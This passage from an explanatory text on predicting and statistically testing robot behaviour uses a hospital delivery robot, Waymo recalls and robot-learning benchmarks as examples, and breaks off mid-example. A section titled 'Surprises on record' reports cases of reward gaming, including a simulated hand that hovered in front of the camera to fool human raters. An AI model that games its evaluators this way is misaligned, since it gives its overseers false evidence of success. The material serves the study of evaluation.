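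Researchers can sometimes explain how emergent behaviour arises. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) analyses how a learning algorithm acquires several object-handling skills before it receives any reward. Engineers can also search for emergent behaviour deliberately. In *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025), an automated search in simulation found ways for a group of simple robots to chase one another in a circle, gather or spread out, and all three behaviours worked on real robots. Two other behaviours, found by a simpler search, could not be transferred to real robots. Once engineers have found a behaviour, they can include it in a prediction, and it is then emergent but no longer unpredicted.

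The origin of a behaviour still matters to testers. If the behaviour emerged in training, a single robot will show it in the right situation, but if it emerges from interaction between robots, testers may run one robot for years without seeing it. Suppose two hospital robots meet in front of a lift. Each backs away by a metre to let the other go first, sees that the way is clear, moves forward and meets the other again.

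### One drone or the whole swarm?

Trusilo argues that in a swarm of drones, emergent behaviour may make the individual drones less predictable while making the swarm as a whole more reliable. In an invented example, 20 drones search a town for earthquake survivors, and each has a 5% chance of breaking down. If every drone has a fixed sector, the rescuers know where each one will be, but the search is complete only if all 20 keep flying, which has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the drones instead redistribute the sectors whenever one fails, and any 16 of them can finish in time, the chance of a complete search rises to 99.7%, but the rescuers can no longer predict which drone will fly over which street.

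Trusilo gives the example of the Hunter 2-S, a swarm of military drones that coordinate with one another. He expects the swarm to use individual drones in unpredictable ways, which would make it harder to defend against. Opponents of such swarms can object that the individual drone is no longer explainable, and supporters can reply that the swarm achieves its objective more reliably. Trusilo considers both positions valid, depending on whether one assesses the individual drone or the whole swarm.

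Trusilo's argument, however, compares the predictability of the parts with the reliability of the whole. These are different properties, because a swarm that nearly always reaches its objective could still do so in ways that alarm its operators. The unpredictability he counts as a strength is unpredictability to an enemy, and the operators gain nothing from being surprised themselves.

Bounds are needed at every level at which someone relies on the behaviour or could be hurt by it. The rescue coordinator needs to know that the swarm will cover the town within an hour, while a person on a roof needs to know that no drone will come closer than ten metres. Neither bound requires predicting where each drone will be. For some systems the upper level is indispensable. *Forged at the Edge of Chaos* (Byrnes and Olson) describes weapons whose battlefield function emerges only at scale, so a prediction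 about one device would leave out what the weapon does.

The 99.7% also depends on the drones breaking down independently of one another. Machines that run the same software in the same place often get into trouble together, as Waymo's robotaxis did on a Saturday in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally request a confirmation check. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes robotaxis blocking one another, and says this is hard to resolve if one treats each vehicle as independent.

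The cars were designed to ask for confirmation, and each may have done so no more often than expected. If one dark junction in 20 leads to a request, 40 junctions in a small power cut produce two requests and 7,000 produce 350. The rate per junction is the same, but the people answering the requests receive far more of them per hour. At the level of the fleet, the power cut meets the clause on rates. Waymo had introduced the checks early in its deployment and found them effective in smaller outages. After the large power cut, it began adapting them to the size of its fleet. A hospital with six robots could prepare for the same problem by stating how many may be waiting for a porter at once.

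### Seven cases from the hospital

Some cases are clear under the definition and others are debatable. In the table below, the maker has stated that the robot will get stuck at the glass fire door on at most 15 of 1,000 trips.

| What happens | Unpredicted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The robot gets stuck at the fire door on 10 of 1,000 trips | No | The failure is known and within its stated rate |
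| It gets stuck there on 50 of 1,000 trips | Yes | The clause on rates |
| It takes a new route through radiology | No | The bounds do not mention routes |
| It passes a porter at 0.45 m, and nobody minds | Yes | The clause on limits |
| After a software update, it reverses out of lifts instead of turning round | No | It keeps to its distance and speed |
| A teenager leaps at it, and it swerves to within 0.3 m of a patient | Yes, if the stated circumstances include such people | The clauses on circumstances and limits |
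| It waits at the fire door until someone opens it, then follows them through | No | It arrives without breaking a limit |

When a hospital robot gets stuck five times as often as before, the unpredicted behaviour is the frequency of the stops. A nurse who reports each stop will describe 50 familiar events. Only someone who counts the stops will notice that the prediction has failed, so the hospital has to assign someone to count them.

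It seems better to count passing a porter at 0.45 m as a breach, even though nobody was hurt, and to record its severity separately. The Zurich schema does this in part by reserving amber for surprises without serious consequences. An evaluator who excuses the breach is judging the prediction by its consequences, which were partly luck, since the next person might be on crutches. If the distance sensor is only accurate to within 10 cm, the maker should say so in the prediction rather than after a reading of 0.45 m.

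The update is harmless in itself, but the hospital's ten thousand uneventful trips with version 4 are evidence only about version 4. The maker has to state again what the robot will do with version 5, even if the text stays the same, and the count of trips restarts from zero. Otherwise a robot could keep a clean record based on trips made with software it no longer runs.

People are likely to dispute whether the teenager's conduct belongs to intended use. The hospital's domain includes adults and children on foot, and children do leap at things. If the maker wanted to exclude such behaviour, it should have done so before the trial. Even then, the behaviour would be foreseeable misuse and should be counted separately. In doubtful cases, the hospital could show an outsider a recording that stops just before the robot reacts, so that the reaction can't influence their judgement, and ask whether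 the person's behaviour falls within the domain.

The robot that follows people through the fire door is the hardest case for the definition. Nobody foresaw this behaviour, and next week the robot might follow someone into an operating theatre. But it delivered the linen and kept its distance, and if every new way of succeeding counted as unpredicted, makers would have to list every way of doing the job in advance. Developers often welcome new methods like this. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a controller for simulated household chores that tries to recover from its mistakes, sometimes by switching to the other arm. Its training included no examples of recovery, and its developers call the behaviour promising.

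The hospital can record the trick without calling it a failure. It can keep a second list, of new behaviour that broke no bound, and review it regularly to see whether another bound is needed. "The robot enters only the rooms on its route" would be a reasonable addition. It would apply from the day the hospital adopted it, so the earlier trips would still count as predicted.

### Surprises on record

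Researchers have reported surprising learned behaviour for decades, mostly in simulators. Lehman and colleagues selected 32 examples from digital evolution, in which a program repeatedly copies and varies the highest-scoring candidates. In 1994 Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their average speed over the ground, hoping that they would evolve clever ways of moving. Instead, they grew tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over. A few of the examples involve physical robots. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots that were supposed to drive towards a light. Some drove into it backwards, and others approached it while spinning. Spinning helped the robots cope better with differences in their hardware and get stuck in corners less often.

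*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 stories from machine learning more broadly. It distinguishes cases in which the reward was flawed from cases in which the reward was reasonable but the training environment allowed things it shouldn't have. In one case of a flawed reward, a simulated robot hand was meant to grasp objects, and people judged it by watching video clips and choosing the one that looked more successful. They saw the scene from only one angle, so the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object. In a case where the environment allowed too much, researchers removed the rule that ended a trial when a simulated humanoid's body dropped too low. The humanoid fell over and slid along on its hips, with its feet rarely touching the ground.

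None of these cases strictly meets the definition, because they occurred during development rather than in intended use, and the researchers had expectations but no written bounds. A buyer also can't use the collections to estimate how common such behaviour is, since both contain only stories that somebody found worth telling. Lehman and colleagues picked theirs from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. The stories do show that capable people have repeatedly failed to foresee what training would produce, which is a reason for designers to write their predictions down.

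Recent papers on physical robots report milder surprises. In *SymmGrid* (2026), a robot arm that learned directly on the hardware had to move a soft crocheted ball from one tray to another. An earlier system had always pinched its object, but this one also slid the ball with either side of a finger, or pressed it down and dragged it. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a four-legged robot had to push a cube to a goal. When it lost sight of the cube, it backed off and turned to look for it. The demonstrations in its training data contained a much poorer strategy of retreating blindly, sometimes dragging the cube further away.

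In both cases, the robot succeeded by an unplanned method. Neither case meets the clause on limits or the clause on rates unless it breaks a stated bound. If the arm were handling ripe fruit and its maker had promised a maximum downward force, the same pressing and dragging could break that promise.

Wear can change the circumstances that a prediction assumes. In *The Open Ant* (2026), a physical robot gradually wore holes in its feet while learning to walk. A prediction that assumes intact feet no longer covers that robot, even though it is doing the same task in the same room. The hospital robot's wheels will wear down too, so its maker should include the machine's condition in the stated circumstances.

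The clearest breaches come from robots that work among the public. Waymo's robotaxis have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025 some of them stopped or slowed down and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, traces this to a software release of 20 August. The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and make the car move off. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the behaviour and no collisions.

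Each of these events meets the clause on limits if the stated bound is that a car stays stopped until the bus has switched off its lights and retracted its arm. Waymo's engineers, however, found the cause by investigating a rise in the rate at which their cars passed stopped buses. The behaviour came from an interaction between two parts inside one vehicle. Hand-written software could have produced the same clash, so the case is better evidence about updates than about training.

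The illegal passes continued after the repair. According to The Robot Report, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 in the school year, five of them after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, later opened an investigation that included further incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026. A pass after the repair may have a different cause from the earlier ones, but it still counts as unpredicted behaviour, because the prediction was only about what the car would do.

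According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on a recall in July 2026, six Waymo cars drove past closure signs into motorway construction zones in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had taken countermeasures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction, because they had given priority to avoiding other hazards or had failed to recognise the construction zone. An engineer looking for causes might separate the two groups, but someone who relied on the cars to stay out of closed lanes would count 13 failures of the same limit.

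A recall from May 2026 shows that whether behaviour counts as unpredicted can depend on the stated circumstances of use. On 20 April an empty robotaxi on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on the same day Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude more conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads from the cars' approved scope of operation. It was still working on a final remedy. If the bound was that the car stops before such water, its behaviour on 20 April was unpredicted. Another car doing the same under the excluded conditions a day later would have been outside its intended use, and the failure would have been in letting it drive there.

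## How many trials show that a robot stays within its stated bounds?

No number of trials can show that a hospital's delivery robot will never come within 0.5 m of a person. Trials can only show that this happens rarely. How low a rate they can show depends on how many trials there were and how closely they resembled the robot's real work.

### When every trip goes well

Suppose the robot breaks one of its limits on a fraction p of all trips. The chance that a single trip goes well is then 1 − p. If the trips don't influence one another, the chance that n trips in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a large p, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians usually rule out every value of p that would have given the clean run a chance of less than 5%. The largest value left over solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

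p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper limit on the breach rate. For more than a few dozen trips, it is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

| Trips, all without a breach | 95% upper limit on the breach rate | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | One trip in 7 |
| 300 | 1.0% | One trip in 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One trip in 1,000 |

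The hospital's robot takes three months to make 3,000 trips. Even if it stays within its limits on all of them, it could still be a robot that breaks a limit about once a month on average.

The 95% means that if the real breach rate were 0.1% or higher, at most one such test in 20 would show no breaches. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%, which can't be calculated without assuming beforehand which rates are plausible. Some researchers use a stricter two-sided interval, which reserves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, uses this interval and gives a lower limit of 83.2% on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials. That allows a failure rate of up to 16.8%, compared with 13.9% for a one-sided interval.

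A robot must breach its bounds much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. If it breaches on one trip in 10,000, it has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trips without a breach. To have a 95% chance, it must breach on no more than about one trip in 60,000.

### When a few trips go wrong

A single breach doesn't make the trials worthless. The number of rare events in a long series of trips roughly follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is λ, the chance of seeing two or fewer is e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2). This chance falls to 5% when λ reaches 6.3, so two breaches in n trips give an upper limit of 6.3/n. The same method gives the other rows here:

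| Breaches | Upper limit | After 3,000 trips | Trips needed to show 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 0.26% | 7,800 |

The last column applies only if the testers choose the number of trips in advance. If they keep extending the test until the result looks good, they give the robot extra chances to pass. Discarding a failed test and starting again is worse. A robot that breaches its bounds on 1% of trips has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 300 trips, but a maker who runs the test 20 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one clean result. The hospital should therefore ask for the results of every test of that version, including abandoned ones.

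The same arithmetic applies to the stated rates. The maker has said that the robot brakes hard for no visible reason on at most five of 1,000 trips, or 15 in 3,000. If the hospital counts 12, that doesn't show that the rate is within the limit, because a robot with a somewhat higher rate could easily have produced the same count. At 95% confidence, a count of eight or fewer shows that the rate is within the limit, a count of 23 or more shows that it is above the limit, and a count in between shows neither.

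### Harms too rare for testing

Showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, so for the worst accidents the number soon becomes impractical. In an analysis for the RAND Corporation, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock used human drivers as their benchmark. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their finding that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million.

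A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need twelve and a half years. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Reported injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same fleet could show that its injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers in about two months if nobody was hurt.

Driving 275 million miles without a fatal crash would show only that self-driving cars are probably no worse than human drivers. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports that RAND estimated it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. The paper argues that this and similar estimates rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes, and proposes a method for cases with zero to ten fatal crashes.

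Aerospace engineers had encountered the problem much earlier. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that the RAND analysis mentioned neither of two well-known papers from 1993. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, is one of them. A common target for aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Testing for that would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or more than 340 years with 1,000 computers running at once.

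Butler and Finelli also examined two possible ways to avoid so much testing. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the falling rate of failures as programmers repair faults, but they also require too much testing. Fault-tolerant software runs several programs written by separate teams. If each of two programs fails in one hour out of 100,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. However, the engineers would have to show that the failures are independent, and confirming that joint failures are so rare takes as much testing as before.

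This applies to the hospital robot too. Its scanner and its cameras simultaneously missed the patient with a leg in plaster on a stool. So even if each misses only one person in 1,000, we can't multiply the figures and conclude that both miss only one person in a million.

In the other 1993 paper, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method. If someone starts with no opinion about a robot's breach rate, treats all low rates as equally plausible, and then sees n clean trips, the probability that the next m trips will also be clean is n/(n + m). After 3,000 clean trips, the robot therefore has only an even chance of completing another 3,000 without a breach. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that science can support only "relatively modest" claims about how reliable a program is.

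*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing when validating software at its most demanding safety level. The standard also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate through such testing.

### What earlier evidence can add

The rule of three does not account for anything engineers knew about the robot before its first trip. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* considers this unrealistic, because nobody would develop a vehicle without first taking many precautions. The contributor prefers to ask how much test driving adds to the claims one could already make.

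Bayesian statistics can answer this question, but the ordinary version needs a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible breach rate, and hardly anyone can supply one honestly. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two beliefs and uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

Suppose the hospital wants to be 95% confident that the robot breaches on at most one trip in 1,000. Based on simulations and the record of similar carts, its engineers are already 80% confident that the rate is at most one in 10,000. They have no opinion about how the remaining 20% is distributed. In the worst case, the whole 80% sits at exactly one in 10,000 and the whole 20% just above one in 1,000. A good robot is then as likely to fail as their belief allows, and a bad one is as hard to detect as possible. After n clean trips, their confidence is at least

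0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

It reaches 95% after about 1,730 trips. The result depends heavily on where the engineers start:

| Confidence before the trials that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Confidence after 3,000 clean trips that it is at most 1 in 1,000 | Clean trips needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 1,730 |
| 50% | 94% | 3,270 |
| 20% | 79% | 4,810 |

Engineers who were 95% confident from the start would need no trials, so an evaluator has to examine the reasons for their initial confidence as closely as the trials. Some reasons support only one of the bounds. A mechanical speed limiter is excellent evidence that the robot will not exceed 1 m/s, but it is not evidence of how close the robot will come to people. The engineers depend on the learned controller to maintain that distance.

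Trials add very little confidence that a robot meets its target for extremely rare harms, so nearly all of that confidence has to come from the design. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, 10,000 hours without a failure barely raise the worst-case confidence, because a system that fails ten times as often as the target allows would very probably have passed too.

### Behaviour that nobody has seen yet

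A robot can stay within its bounds on all 3,000 trips and still do things nobody expected, such as following people through a fire door. If the hospital keeps a list of these unexpected behaviours, it can estimate how likely the next trip is to produce a new kind.

The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next trip will show a new kind of behaviour is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of trips. If six kinds on the hospital's list appeared exactly once in 3,000 trips, the estimate is 0.2%. At 1,000 trips a month, the staff should expect about two new kinds in the coming month.

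This method works because a trip's behaviour would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 2,999 trips if none of them showed the same kind of behaviour. That is true of six trips, so the chance that the next trip will be a surprise is about six in 3,000. With so few cases the estimate is rough, and the true figure could easily be twice as high.

The result also depends on how the staff sort behaviour into kinds. Braking for a reflection and braking for a balloon could be two kinds, each seen once, or one kind seen twice. If the staff merge them, the count of kinds seen once falls from six to four, although the robot's behaviour hasn't changed. The hospital should therefore write its sorting rules before the trials. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so the next new kind of behaviour could be a harmless detour or a collision.

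The Good–Turing estimate is misleading when the log is empty. No kind of behaviour has appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of new behaviour is zero. For the same 3,000 uneventful trips, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1%, which is more sensible. The log may also be empty because nobody recorded what happened.

### What breaks the calculation

All of these methods assume that the trips are independent, that they are a fair sample of the robot's real work, and that the robot does not change. Hospitals and manufacturers can easily violate any of these assumptions without noticing.

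Trips on the same day tend to resemble one another. For instance, low sun affects every trip that afternoon. Suppose the robot made its 3,000 trips over 100 days, at 30 a day, and the results of trips on the same day have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of trips by 1 + 29 × 0.1, or 3.9. The 3,000 trips then count as about 770 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.4%. If the robot never breached its bounds, the testers can't estimate the correlation from the results and have to assume a value.

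They can also count larger units. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which industrial robots do one job after another without anyone resetting the scene, recommends this because each job depends on how earlier jobs left the scene. It either treats a whole run as the statistical unit or requires the analysis to account for the dependence between jobs. For the hospital, 100 days without a breach would show that the robot breaches a limit on at most 3% of days.

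Trials are also a poor guide if they leave out part of the robot's work. Suppose a fifth of the robot's real trips fall within visiting hours, but the maker tests it only at night. If the robot breaches its bounds on 1% of visiting-hour trips, that is 0.2% of all trips, yet 3,000 night trips may reveal no breaches. Testers who deliberately over-sample rare situations have to reweight the results to match real use before applying these formulas.

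Repeating trips in the same few places helps less than it seems to. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, derive the variance of a measured success rate when a robot makes J attempts at each task in each of K randomly chosen scenes:

(σ² + B/J) / K

Here σ² is the variance of the success rate between scenes, and B is the variance due to chance within a scene. More attempts per scene reduce only B/J. Even with infinitely many attempts per scene, the variance of the estimate would still be σ²/K, which only new scenes can lower.

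Suppose the hospital robot completes 90% of its trips without calling for help, but the rate varies between corridors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. B is then 0.08. If the hospital runs 300 trips on three corridors, 100 in each, the measured success rate has a standard error of 6 percentage points. Spreading the same trips over 30 corridors, ten in each, reduces it to 2.4 points.

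If a maker updates the robot's software every month, the count restarts each time, so no version makes more than 1,000 trips and the upper limit never falls below 0.3%. If the controller kept learning in use and changed every night, each version would make only 30 trips, and the limit would be 9.5%.

Developers often use a robot's test results to produce the next version of its controller. In *CLIFT* (2026), a method for adapting a Google robot model to humanoids, developers run 100 trials per task in each cycle and then train on the same trials. This improves the robot efficiently, but each set of results describes a controller that the developers are about to replace.

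Earlier trips can still count as prior evidence if the engineers can argue that an update did not change the relevant behaviour. Such arguments are risky, as Waymo's school-bus recall shows.

### How robot researchers test

Papers on robot learning rarely report close to 300 trials of the same task, and they mostly measure how often a robot succeeds, which is reliability rather than predictability. A buyer can still use their trial counts to judge roughly how much evidence usually supports a published result.

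*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) surveys 113 papers on robot hands. Of these, 89 report experiments on real robots, but 19 of those never state the number of trials. Among the 39 that give a number per task or condition, the most common figure is 10 and the median is 15. Papers since 2025 are slightly more likely to state a number, but the numbers have not grown. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) examines 13 well-known papers on robots that learn from images and, in most cases, language. These papers typically report 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gives confidence intervals.

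*RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, puts the 95% margin of error for ten trials at about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task, which narrows the margin to about 10 points. Arkhangelskiy calculates that a margin of 5 points requires about 380 trials. Distinguishing a controller with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% rate takes about 350 trials of each, given the usual target of an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

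The Toyota Research Institute tested far more thoroughly in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). A large behaviour model is a controller trained on many tasks at once, in this case with about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. The researchers tested whether such models, after further training on a particular task, outperform controllers trained on that task alone. They ran 50 real trials for each combination of task, controller and condition, and usually 200 in simulation, for a total of 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

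The researchers also tried to keep the testers from influencing the results. For each starting arrangement of objects, every controller was run once, in random order. The tester used an overlay on the camera image to put everything back in the same place, and did not know which controller was running. Afterwards, other people checked about 27% of a larger set of nearly 2,700 real trials and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of the trials they checked. That error rate is tolerable when success rates are near 50%, but it would be far too high for confirming a breach rate of 0.1%, because most of the recorded breaches could be mistakes.

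Averaged over tasks, the large models with further training performed better, and they needed three to five times less data for new tasks in demanding conditions. But in 89 of 200 simulated trials of turning a cup upside down, a robot controlled by one of these models never left its starting position before time ran out. This happened under ordinary conditions and not when the researchers changed the lighting, colours and textures. Ten trials would almost certainly have revealed a behaviour this common, but they would probably miss one that occurred in 2% of cases.

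The study also shows how hard it can be to retest a controller after changing it. After the evaluations, the researchers found that they had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. Repeating the real trials would have been too expensive, so they corrected the error and ran a smaller check in simulation. The corrected model performed similarly to the original in ordinary conditions but better in altered ones.

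On the project's website, Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers "may be measuring statistical noise". In most cases, 50 trials leave a confidence interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide. If a robot stays within its bounds in all 50 trials, the upper limit on its breach rate is 5.8%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the hospital would need 60 times as many trials, all without a breach.

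Researchers can run fewer trials by using a sequential test, which lets them check results as they come in and stop early. If they applied an ordinary test after every trial and stopped as soon as it showed a difference, they would find false differences far more often than the nominal 5% of the time. Sequential tests prevent this by setting stricter thresholds. The Toyota team used a sequential test, and *Physical AI* describes another that needs up to 32% fewer trials than comparable methods.

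Graded scores further reduce the number of trials needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to scores that distinguish a robot that nearly finished from one that never moved. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a difference that takes 80 trials to establish from successes and failures alone can take only 18 with a graded score. The hospital could use the robot's closest distance to a person on each trip as its graded score. A robot that usually stays 0.9 m away is more reassuring than one that usually stays 0.52 m away, although both pass.

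### From one laboratory to another

A buyer also needs to know whether a maker's results can be repeated elsewhere. In *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025) ran the same positioning test three times on both an industrial arm and a humanoid. The arm's average error was 0.017 mm every time, while the humanoid's average changed noticeably between runs. Weng and colleagues attribute the changes partly to the robot and partly to the test, which they had adapted from a standard for industrial arms.

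Small changes in the set-up can matter as much as the choice of controller. In Arkhangelskiy's experiments, a robot arm moved objects between two containers. Changing the position of the camera and a container shifted one controller's completion rate by 22 points, more than the gap between the two best controllers. In simulation, *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) obtained success rates of 68%, 78% and 88% from the same controller by changing the simulator's version and how it generated random scenes, neither of which the original paper had specified.

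Gläßer and colleagues compared two mobile robots, Spot and Stretch, in two laboratories in different countries. In 568 trials, the robots opened doors and drawers in randomly arranged shelves. Spot opened 88% of the drawers and Stretch 64%. But Spot opened only 65% in one small subset of scenes, and Stretch opened 71% in another. A laboratory that tested Spot only on the first subset and Stretch only on the second would have wrongly ranked Stretch higher. The same researcher rebuilt the shared scenes in both laboratories, so the study doesn't measure how much results vary when different teams rebuild them.

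Another approach is to let the laboratories differ and average their results. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025), testers at seven institutions chose their own tasks and compared pairs of controllers without knowing which was which. According to *RoboColosseum* (2026), the 612 comparisons produced a ranking closer to that of an exhaustive evaluation than conventional single-site tests did. However, all the laboratories used the same type of robot, and because testers chose their own tasks, it is hard to isolate the effect of any one factor. A hospital also can't learn from a ranking how often the best controller breaks a limit.

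Success rates averaged over many tasks can be quite stable. *RoboDojo* (2026) repeated its evaluation of 18 real tasks three times, and each controller's overall success rate had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points. Chance has more influence on the success rate for a single task, which is the figure a hospital needs if it buys a robot for that task. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) ran each task at only one of its test stations, so it can't show whether another station would have given the same result. Some of its test objects also wore out during the evaluation, and one camera was out of position for all but one of the controllers.

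Individual robots of the same model differ too. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) addresses this by testing on two robots that had contributed no training data, with 60 trials on each for every task and controller. A hospital that buys six robots could similarly divide its 3,000 trips among all six, because 3,000 clean trips with one robot would not reveal a badly mounted scanner on another.

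## How can testers find rare behaviour that ordinary trials miss?

Suppose that on one trip in 10,000, the hospital's robot passes a patient who is resting a leg on a stool. This will probably not happen in 3,000 ordinary trips, so the hospital is unlikely to discover that the robot hits the patient's foot. A tester could set up the situation in five minutes. Most methods for finding rare behaviour similarly concentrate trials on situations that are likely to cause trouble. The results then don't directly show how often the trouble occurs in real use, so testers have to work that out separately.

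### Writing scenarios

Scenario-based testing, according to *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026), evaluates automated vehicles in representative and safety-critical situations rather than only by total mileage. A scenario describes a sequence of events and what the robot should do. Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026), in *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, a survey of software testing in robotics, divide a test case into four parts. For the patient with the stool, these could be:

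- Before the test: the robot stands 5 m from a seated dummy whose leg rests on a stool 40 cm high.
- Input: an order to deliver linen to a room beyond the dummy.
- Expected outcome: the robot stays at least 0.5 m from every part of the dummy, including the foot, and never exceeds 1 m/s.
- After the test: the robot has arrived, or has stopped and called for help.

Testers rarely have time to try every combination of conditions. Even the hospital's short list of floors, lighting, crowding, people and lift situations gave 540 combinations. Combinatorial testing requires only that every pair of conditions occur together at least once, and 20 well-chosen scenarios are enough to do this for the hospital's list. However, the robot may fail only when three conditions coincide, such as crutches, dim light and a crowd, and the 20 scenarios may not include that combination.

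Scenarios also cover only what somebody has thought of, so they do little to uncover the hazards ISO 21448 calls unknown. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* adds that many existing approaches can handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

### Letting a program search for failures

Testers can use a search program to look for scenarios that nobody has thought of. In a simulated hospital, for example, the program sets where people walk, when doors open and how bright the lights are. After each run it calculates how close the robot came to breaking a limit, then slightly varies the most dangerous runs and tries again. Chur and colleagues describe several tools that do this for robots, as well as fuzz testing, which feeds a system huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs. The tool MDPFuzz fuzzes learned controllers by changing the starting situation and checking whether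 the controller then behaves unsafely or abnormally.

The search program can be trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for making the robot fail. *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (Cho and Behl, 2020) describes such a program, trained against a simulated self-driving car. It learned to create dense fog, which disabled the car's perception and made it stop mid-drive. This finding is useful only if the car is meant to drive in dense fog. Testers should therefore confine the search to the robot's domain. Otherwise, a search in the simulated hospital would soon turn off all the lights, although the maker has already excluded power cuts.

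Even within the domain, a search may produce far-fetched failures, such as one where six people throw themselves at the robot at once. Adaptive stress testing also rewards the search program for choosing likely events, so the program looks for the most probable way the robot could fail.

An unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a robot is safe. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues had a neural network control the eight cars nearest to a simulated automated vehicle and rewarded it for causing crashes. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because crashes were so rare that nearly all of the training data contained nothing useful. When the researchers discarded the moments in which no crash was near, which made up 99.3% of the data, the network learned to cause crashes, for instance by surrounding the vehicle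 with three cars. Someone who had tried only the first method might have concluded that the same vehicle was hard to crash.

### Working out how often a failure would occur

Causing a failure on purpose shows that it is possible but not how common it is. Importance sampling can estimate its frequency, provided the testers know how much more common they have made each situation. The estimated rate of an event in real use is

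(1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of trials, and xᵢ is the situation in trial i. I(xᵢ) is 1 if the event happened in that trial and 0 otherwise. P is the probability of the situation in real use, and Q is its probability in the test. The weight P/Q reduces the influence of situations that the testers have made more common.

Suppose that on one trip in 1,000, someone with a walking frame comes out of a doorway just ahead of the robot. The testers devote half of 1,000 trials to this situation, and the robot comes too close in four of them:

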